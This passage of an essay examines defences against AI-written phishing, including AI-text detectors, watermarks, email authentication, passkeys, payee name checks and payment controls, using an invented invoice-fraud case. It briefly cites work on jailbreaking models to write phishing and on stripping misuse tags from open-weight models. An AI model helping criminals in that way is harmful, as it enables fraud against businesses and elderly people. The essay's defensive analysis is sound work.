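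Employees who paste a doubtful email into a chatbot also get unreliable results. In *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, Bartell (2026) put 2,000 human-written emails through three public chatbots six times each. ChatGPT accepted them all but scored them inconsistently from run to run. Microsoft's Copilot processed fewer emails but judged those accurately, and Google's Gemini often returned partial or garbled answers.

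### Detecting AI writing is not detecting fraud

Recognising machine writing helps to detect phishing only if criminals use language models and honest people write differently, but many honest people now use the same tools. Programs may be getting better at recognising machine writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest models can identify the author of a text, human or AI, from that text alone.

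*Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs. Of those, 51% used it for writing and editing, or about a quarter of all workers. In an Omni Calculator survey of 921 workers, 52% of senior leaders used AI for work communication several times a day, compared with 22% of staff without managerial duties. Fraudsters often pose as senior leaders, so the genuine emails they imitate are among the most likely to contain AI-written prose. Two in five of the workers in that survey had also stopped leaving small typos in their messages since adopting AI.

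*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by late 2024 language models had written or altered up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) describes an experiment across 66 firms in which a generative AI tool saved staff about two hours a week on email. Nobody seems to have measured well how much ordinary mail AI writes, and surveys and press releases are only rough guides.

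A perfect detector of AI-written text would do little to identify phishing. Suppose that models write half of all phishing and a quarter of legitimate mail. An AI-written message then has twice the usual odds of being fraudulent, which raises the probability from about 0.1% to 0.2%. In some frauds, AI authorship may even be slight evidence that a message is legitimate, if honest executives adopt AI faster than the people impersonating them. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) put AI's share of spam at 51% in April 2025 but found that its share of business email compromise, the costlier fraud, was growing much more slowly.

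AI-text detectors have trouble classifying human text that a model has only lightly polished, according to *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025). Such a program could fail to distinguish an invoice reminder that a supplier wrote and a chatbot corrected for grammar from one that a chatbot wrote for a criminal.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words, so that a program with the key can identify the text later. *Machine Learning and Watermarking for Accurate Detection of AI-Generated Phishing Emails* (Wall, 2025) proposes using watermarks alongside ordinary classifiers to trace where a text came from. This helps only when the attacker uses a watermarked model, and criminals can run open models offline, as *GuardPhish* (2026) stresses. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse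 Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) finds that an attacker can largely remove a watermark or similar hidden tag and keep the message. A watermark also wouldn't distinguish phishing from honest mail written with the same model, because both would carry it.

### What software gains and what attackers can rehearse

The best argument for software is that it checks the last email of the day in the same way as the first, whereas the people who clicked in the training trials were mostly busy and not thinking about phishing. Software can also compare messages across inboxes, which no single agent could do in the estate agency case that Proofpoint described. Neither advantage depends much on judging an email's wording.

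Screening is cheap as well. Heiding and colleagues put the cost at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails in 2024, and estimated that most models would already prevent more losses than they cost to run. The attacker still has the advantage, because a defender has to screen every email. If 1 email in 1,000 is fraudulent, the defender spends $3 to $9 per fraudulent email, while the attacker spends about four cents writing it.

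Attackers can also test their messages against filters before sending them. Phishing kits already rewrite messages that test filters block, and *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) argues that attackers, who have the same models as defenders, can refine a text until it passes. This is a serious objection to filters that read only the text, but it has less force against those that also use the recipient's past correspondence and other people's inboxes, since an outsider has no copy of either to test against. Such testing should therefore weaken the evidence from a message's wording faster than the evidence from these other sources.

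False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Blocking a genuine invoice or job offer does harm, and staff who often have to release genuine mail from quarantine may start releasing everything they find there. Filters therefore let doubtful messages through, and people have to judge them.

Filtering makes training people to spot tells less useful than tests with unfiltered phishing suggest. Suppose that 60 of 100 phishing emails contain an obvious tell, and that a filter stops 95% of those and half of the others. Three emails with a tell and 20 without one reach the inbox, so a course on obvious tells applies to 13% of the phishing that people see instead of 60%.

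## Evidence on defences that do not rely on spotting the fake

Some phishing will get past the filters and convince the person who reads it. Several defences still work at that point, because they depend on a device, a phone call or a bank's records, whatever the reader thinks of the message. An invented request helps to show how. Priya pays the bills at the museum where Marta plans exhibitions, and one Tuesday she receives this email:

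> Hi Priya, Thanks for settling the March invoice so quickly. We've moved our business account to a different bank, so could you use the details below for the £18,400 due on the 28th? Let me know if you need anything else from us. Best, Tom

Tom does the accounts at Halden Crates, which packs and transports the museum's loans, and the email reads like his. The amount and the date are right, and suppliers do sometimes change banks, but the new account belongs to a thief.

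### Whether the email came from the supplier

Email's original design had no check on the sender, so anyone can type any address into the "from" line. Three later standards let the receiving server check the sender. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiver verifies the signature with a key that the domain's owner has published. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the address that the reader sees. It also lets the domain's owner ask other servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

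The result for Priya's email depends on how the thief sent it.

| How the thief sends the email | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| Forges Halden's exact address | Fails, and Priya's server can reject it if Halden has asked for that |
| Registers a domain that resembles Halden's | Can pass, because the thief owns the domain |
| Opens a free mail account with Tom's name on it | Passes for the free provider's domain |
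| Writes from Tom's real mailbox | Passes |

AutoSPF's *AI-Powered Phishing 2026*, a vendor's blog post, is right that email authentication standards verify infrastructure, not content. It goes too far in calling them the last signal that a machine can verify, since a filter can still compare a message with the recipient's past correspondence. The obvious way for attackers to get round the standards is to use look-alike domains, which SANS Internet Storm Center, a service that tracks attacks, considers very easy to create.

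Sender authentication is still worth having because it stops thieves from forging a sender's exact address, which no reader could detect. But it cannot help when the thief is using Tom's own account. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, invoice fraud often involves intercepted email or a compromised account. Yubico's *The rise of AI-driven phishing attacks* describes how intruders set up rules inside a mailbox to forward and send mail automatically, so they can redirect payments without the owner noticing. A thief who can read Tom's mail also knows the amount and date of the payment and how Tom signs off.

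### Sign-ins that a fake site cannot use

Halden can make its mailboxes much harder to steal by changing how its staff log in. A password or a one-time code sent by text message works for whoever types it. If Tom follows a link to a copy of his login page and enters both, software behind the page can pass them to the real site before the code expires. SANS Internet Storm Center generalises that a login method is not fundamentally phishing-resistant if the user has to decide which credential to give to which site.

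A passkey takes that decision away from the user. It works like this:

1. When Tom sets up a passkey, his phone or laptop creates two linked keys. The public key goes to his mail provider. The private key stays on the device or in Tom's password manager, filed under the provider's domain.
2. To log him in, the provider sends a random number, called a challenge.
3. Tom's browser looks for a passkey filed under the domain that it is connected to, and Tom approves its use with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
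4. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the domain.
5. The provider checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the signed challenge and domain are the right ones.

On a fake site, the process stops at the third step. The browser is connected to a different domain, however similar it looks to Tom, so it finds no passkey to offer. A signature made for the fake domain would fail at the fifth step, and an old signature would fail because each login has a new challenge. Even if Tom believes the page is real, he knows no secret to type into it. A security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone, gives the same protection.

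SANS Internet Storm Center calls a password manager the simplest step towards a defence that doesn't rely on spotting the fake, because it recognises which site the user is visiting and fills in the matching password. But users can often override it, and may do so if they are convinced the site is real.

In 2019 Google published a year-long study of real attacks, conducted with two American universities. Codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. No user who logged in only with a security key fell victim to targeted phishing. People who choose security keys are probably more careful than average, but care alone is unlikely to explain why none of them fell victim.

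In July 2022, a phishing attack on the internet company Cloudflare fooled some employees but still failed. At least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the company's login page. By Cloudflare's own account, three of them entered their passwords. The attackers tried the passwords but could not log in, because every employee also had to use a security key.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 90% had heard of passkeys and 75% had enabled at least one. The alliance promotes passkeys, however, and its online survey left out the people least at ease with technology. In its earlier index of deployments at companies such as Amazon, Google and PayPal, many accounts were eligible for a passkey (FIDO Alliance, 2025).

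A passkey protects an account less if someone can still log in without it. If Tom's provider still accepts a password and a code as a fallback, a phisher can use a fake page to collect those instead. The workplace part of the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) covers only organisations with at least 500 employees. Halden is far smaller, and the museum's exposure depends on what Halden has done.

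### Ways round a strong login

A help desk has to be able to restore access for employees who lose their phones, so an attacker can get around a passkey by calling and pretending to be one of them. Okta, which sells sign-in software, warned in August 2023 that callers had persuaded help-desk staff at several American companies to reset the login protections of people with high levels of access. The help desk therefore needs its own check, such as calling the employee on a number the company already has.

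Thieves can also wait until Tom has signed in. The provider then gives his browser a token, known as a session cookie, so that he does not have to sign in again for every message. Anyone with a copy of the token may be able to act as Tom. SC Media's *Preparing users for the newest wave of AI-powered phishing* describes criminal services that collect these tokens through cloned login pages. A passkey blocks that route, because Tom cannot log in through the clone, but it does not stop malicious software already on his laptop from stealing the token. Shorter sessions, and tokens that work on only one device, reduce the damage.

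Third, an attacker may persuade Tom to approve a new device or application on the genuine site, and his passkey will correctly confirm that Tom approved it.

Passkeys and similar methods are close to being the only reliable defence against phishing that steals passwords and codes. SC Media calls them the only reliable solution to phishing, but they would not stop the attack on Priya, whose email contains no login page. The scam works if she changes a supplier's bank details in the accounts system, where she is already signed in, and then makes an ordinary payment.

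### Controls on the payment

#### Ringing the supplier

The oldest control is a phone call. *Protect your business online*, an official guide for firms in Northern Ireland, advises them to contact a sender using details they already know, never those in the email. This is out-of-band verification, a check through a channel that the message did not supply. Priya rings the number in Halden's signed contract, and Tom tells her that Halden has not changed banks. The check works whether the thief used a look-alike domain or Tom's own mailbox, and however well the email was written.

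The call fails if the thief supplied the number. A thief in Tom's mailbox can add a new mobile number to his signature, or write a month earlier asking to update Halden's contact details. Priya therefore has to take the number from a record that predates the request and that nobody can change by email.

Cloned voices weaken phone checks much more when the attacker arranges the call. Yubico expects voice and video to lose their value as proof of identity, and on such calls they have already lost much of it, as at Arup. When Priya dials Halden's old number herself, a thief with a perfect copy of Tom's voice would also have to intercept the line or be in Halden's office. She should not rely on recognising Tom or accept a call from "Tom" in place of her own.

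#### A second approver

Many organisations require two people to approve a payment. Suppose each would miss one fraud in ten. If they judge independently, both miss only one in a hundred. But if the museum's director looks at the same flawless email, or simply trusts Priya, the pair still misses about one in ten. The director adds more by asking whether Priya made the call, whom she spoke to and where she found the number. It also helps if the person who edits a supplier's bank details cannot release payments to that supplier, because a thief who takes over one employee's account cannot do both.

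#### Matching the name to the account

Banks can check who owns the new account, which Priya cannot do. In Australia, this check runs the first time a customer pays a given account. According to Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026), the system compares the name and account number the payer enters with the receiving bank's records. If they match, it displays the account name for confirmation. It also displays the name for a near match, such as "Smyth" for "Smith", so that the payer can decide. If nothing matches, it warns the payer but hides the name if the account belongs to a private person.

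If the thief's account is in a stranger's name, Priya sees that it does not match "Halden Crates". She can still make the payment, because the check only informs her. A thief can also give her a plausible explanation for the mismatch in advance, such as that a parent company now collects Halden's money, or use an account whose name resembles Halden's.

A warning gives the payer a reason to look further. A customer at a bank in Newcastle, Australia, was about to send A$6,000 to a business that appeared legitimate when the name check showed a mismatch. Branch staff suggested checking the firm's registration and insurance. The customer returned the next day and confirmed that the business was a scam.

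#### Holding the money back

Since 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay does not detect fraud by itself, and Priya might suspect nothing for all three days. But most frauds are discovered eventually, as the one at Arup was, and a delay allows more time for that to happen before the money is sent.

### What banks and regulators have measured

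Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how much call-backs or second approvers save. The best figures are for the name check. It covers more than 99% of payments made through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. Banks were running over 2.7 million checks a day by the end of 2025, according to *Pay.UK publishes 2025 Annual Report*.

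UK Finance counts losses from frauds in which the victims made the payment themselves. In the first three rows of the table, the victim meant to pay or obey somebody real, but the money went to someone else. In the other four, the victim paid the intended person or firm, who was a fraudster.

| Losses in £ million | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud, including changed bank details | 68.8 | 49.5 | 41.3 |
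| Fake chief executive | 4.8 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| Fake police or bank staff | 90.9 | 109.8 | 55.5 |
| Goods that never arrive | 51.1 | 67.0 | 118.1 |
| Fake investments | 109.4 | 114.1 | 221.5 |
| Romance fraud | 17.8 | 31.3 | 39.2 |
| Fees paid in advance | 22.2 | 32.2 | 58.4 |

Since 2022, losses have fallen in frauds where a name check could reveal a mismatch and risen in those where the name would be correct. Cases of invoice fraud fell from 4,721 in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025. They kept falling after fluent language models became available, even though better writing should help this kind of fraud most.

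The pattern fits what a name check can and cannot do, but it does not prove that the check caused it. Banks added warnings and better detection over the same years, and UK Finance credits publicity campaigns, as well as warnings during payment, for the fall in frauds by fake police and bank staff. Some criminals may also have moved from the first group of frauds to the second, in which case the check saved less than the full drop in the first group. Invoice losses fell by 36% for businesses between 2020 and 2025, compared with 47% for personal accounts, and businesses now bear 68% of the total. UK Finance explains that businesses regularly make large payments, so a fraudulent one stands out less.

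Australia started its check in July 2025. Losses to payment redirection, the Australian term for this kind of fraud, were A$166.8 million that year, according to Scamwatch's *Targeting scams report*. Eftsure's *$167M lost in 2025* (2026), from a company that sells payment protection, puts the rise on 2024 at 9.3%. The check was running for only half of 2025, so the rise is little evidence for or against it. Later, in Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026), Westpac's head of fraud prevention reported falling redirection losses. ANZ (2026) reported that its customers' losses to all scams fell by 24% between October 2025 and June 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier. Both banks were reporting their own success, and neither had a comparison group.

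At one Australian institution, customers abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match" result. More than 10,000 of these, about 2%, were going to accounts on a shared list of suspected criminal accounts. The rest must include frauds using accounts that were not yet listed, but probably many more typing errors and payments to honest firms whose account name differs from their trading name.

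False alarms are the weak point of the check, as they were for readers and filters. European banks have had to offer a similar service since 9 October 2025, as Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reported a full or partial match in 80% of 180 million checks after the first month in France. The other 36 million ended in a mismatch or no answer. If one honest payment in five produces such a result, it would raise the odds of fraud only fivefold, even if every fraudulent payment produced one too. Britain had roughly one reported scam payment per 11,000 Faster Payments in 2025, so at that rate about one warning in 2,300 would be right. That share should rise as firms correct their records, and fraud is more common among first-time payments than among all payments. But people who meet mostly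 false warnings may learn to ignore them. Australian customers have not yet done so, since they spend about three times as long on a "no match" result as on a match.

A name check does have one advantage over a list of warning signs, in that it is harder to get around. An outsider can easily correct a spelling mistake in an email, but to avoid a name mismatch he needs an account in a suitable name, which is slower and riskier to obtain.

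### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most individuals, very small businesses and charities that fall for such frauds, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, so a bank now loses money when it gives a thief an account. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of these frauds over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The additional controls and administration cost firms between £44 million and £56 million a year.

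Frontier Economics could not compare firms under the rule with firms outside it, because the rule applied to all firms at once. It relied partly on the finding that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst. That fits the theory that the rule changed incentives, but unusually bad figures tend to move back towards the average anyway. Some fraud also moved abroad, where the rule does not apply. If the rule caused all of the increase in fraud abroad, and frauds that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others, the rule's net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics still thinks the net effect is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

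Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation*, a presentation of the study's findings, lists the name check and the law on delays as out of scope. The 21% is therefore evidence that banks can reduce fraud when they have a reason to, but it does not show which control reduced it. Most businesses that lose money to invoice fraud are too large to claim.

### The cost of checking

Staff would soon stop following a rule to verify everything. Suppose Priya makes 3,000 payments a year, 40 of which involve new or changed bank details, and a call to verify a payment takes ten minutes of time worth £25 an hour. Calling about all 3,000 would take 500 hours and cost £12,500, while calling about only the 40 would take under seven hours and cost £167. Invoice fraud cost British businesses an average of about £23,000 per case in 2025, so the 40 calls a year would be worthwhile if they prevented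 one such loss every 138 years.

The calculation leaves out late payments and the irritation of suppliers, but these would have to be enormous to change the answer. The rule is hard to follow on a busy afternoon when the supplier is important and the request seems obviously fine. An accounts system can help by blocking new bank details until a second person has recorded the call, so nobody has to remember the rule or judge the email.

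### Publishing less

If tailored phishing uses public information, people could publish less of it. NCSC's *Suspicious email actions* (2021) advises people to think about what they and others post about them and to review their privacy settings. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the Braunschweig trial, recommends reducing the "public linkability" of personal information, meaning how easily a stranger can connect scattered facts to one person.

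The main problem, implied by the words "and others", is that people do not control everything published about them. Marta can lock her Instagram account, but she does not control the museum's staff page, Dan's posts or the lender's press release. Journalists, academics and elected officials have to be findable to do their jobs. Priya's thief might have learned of Halden from a published contract notice, which a public body may have to issue. UK Finance says impersonators also use data from breaches and earlier scams, which privacy settings cannot remove. A thief with access to Tom's mailbox needs no public information.

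There is little evidence that trimming a public footprint helps. Neither the Braunschweig trial nor the Instagram study measured the effect of doing so, and the Braunschweig results offer little support for it. The Instagram study found that 10 to 15 posts were enough to tailor a message, so cutting an account from 300 posts to 100 would probably achieve nothing. Someone with almost no public footprint would escape automated tailoring but would still receive generic mail. They could still have received the request that seemed to come from a supervisor at the American university.

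An organisation benefits more from withholding a few particular facts than from a general clean-up of its website. It can leave out who approves payments, which system it uses for invoices and when the director is travelling. These facts help a thief choose whom to target and when, and few honest visitors need them.

### What can still be taught

In August 2026, Shelton argued in *Ask a security trainer*, a column for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, that AI makes phishing more effective and more widespread but that people's defences remain "largely the same". His list of defences still includes looking for warning signs such as odd addresses, unrelated links, urgency and unexpected attachments, though the email about Halden's bank has none of the last three. He also recommends a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone.

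Ringing a known number does not depend on the wording of a message, so it works as well against one written by a language model as against a careless forgery. The advice on login codes has held up less well. A code is much better than a password alone, as Google's figures show, but a fake page can collect it, and British criminals now routinely persuade people to hand theirs over. UK Finance reports that such codes have helped to reduce the average loss when criminals shop with stolen card details, from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases reached a record 3.2 million. Advice for 2026 should be to use a passkey wherever a site offers one, and a code where it does not.

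Official advice has only partly moved away from teaching people to spot fakes. The Payment Systems Regulator tells people to hang up on anyone who claims to be from their bank and asks for money, and to call back using public contact details or 159, a British number that connects callers to their bank. On the same page, it says that scam emails "often contain spelling mistakes and poor grammar". That may still be true of bulk scams, but a reader who has learned to expect mistakes may assume that an email without any is safe, as some recipients at the American university apparently did.

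Universities have begun to warn staff about phishing that looks legitimate. The University of Sussex's *Urgent* (2026) passed on an alert in April about a campaign against education, and contrasted it with traditional phishing that "can contain obvious spelling errors or generic wording", but still said everyone should know what to look for. The University of Minnesota's *AI Phishing* tells readers that they are "still the best defense" because of their critical thinking. The advice from Report Fraud, the British police's reporting service, needs less updating, since its main instruction about messages is to verify the sender's identity before giving out personal information.

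A course can replace most lists of flaws with a few rules that apply to every message of a given kind:

- Nobody changes bank details on the strength of an email, a call or a text. Somebody rings the number already on file.
- Nobody reads out a login code or approves a login that they did not start.
- A request for money, passwords or access that arrives by one channel needs confirmation on another.

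Shelton, in *Report examines scams on the rise*, writes that scammers often text staff at the foundation where he works, posing as its executive director and urgently asking them to buy something. Staff can ask the real director on Slack, the foundation's internal chat system, so they do not have to decide whether the text sounds like him.

Rules of this kind are short enough to remember and do not go out of date when models improve. No large trial has tested whether people follow them under pressure. The nearest evidence is the small, promising trial of teaching people to pause and think about a request. The employees who clicked in the Swiss trial knew the rules, so a rule works best when the payment system enforces it.

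BIFOLD also recommends including personalised attacks in training, so that staff know a message can mention their projects and still be false. An hour of this is worthwhile, mainly because it gives staff a reason to follow the rules, but a demonstration will not teach them to tell the next such message from a real one. BIFOLD's other recommendation, to assume that some accounts will be compromised and limit the damage, has stronger support from the field trials, where even staff who had been warned clicked hundreds of times.

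Quick reporting limits that damage. Northern Ireland's Cyber Security Centre asks people to forward suspicious mail because reports help the authorities take down malicious sites and warn others. If money has been sent, the bank needs to be told first. British banks share a system that alerts the receiving bank to stolen money in real time, which greatly improves the chance of freezing it before the thief moves it on. In 2025, victims of invoice fraud got back 48% of their losses through refunds and recoveries, and victims of fraudsters posing as chief executives got back 20%.

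An employee who expects blame may spend those first hours hoping nothing has happened. The University of Minnesota tells readers there is "no shame in getting tricked". If the museum has promised Priya the same, she is more likely to ring the bank the same afternoon that the real Tom asks why Halden has not been paid.
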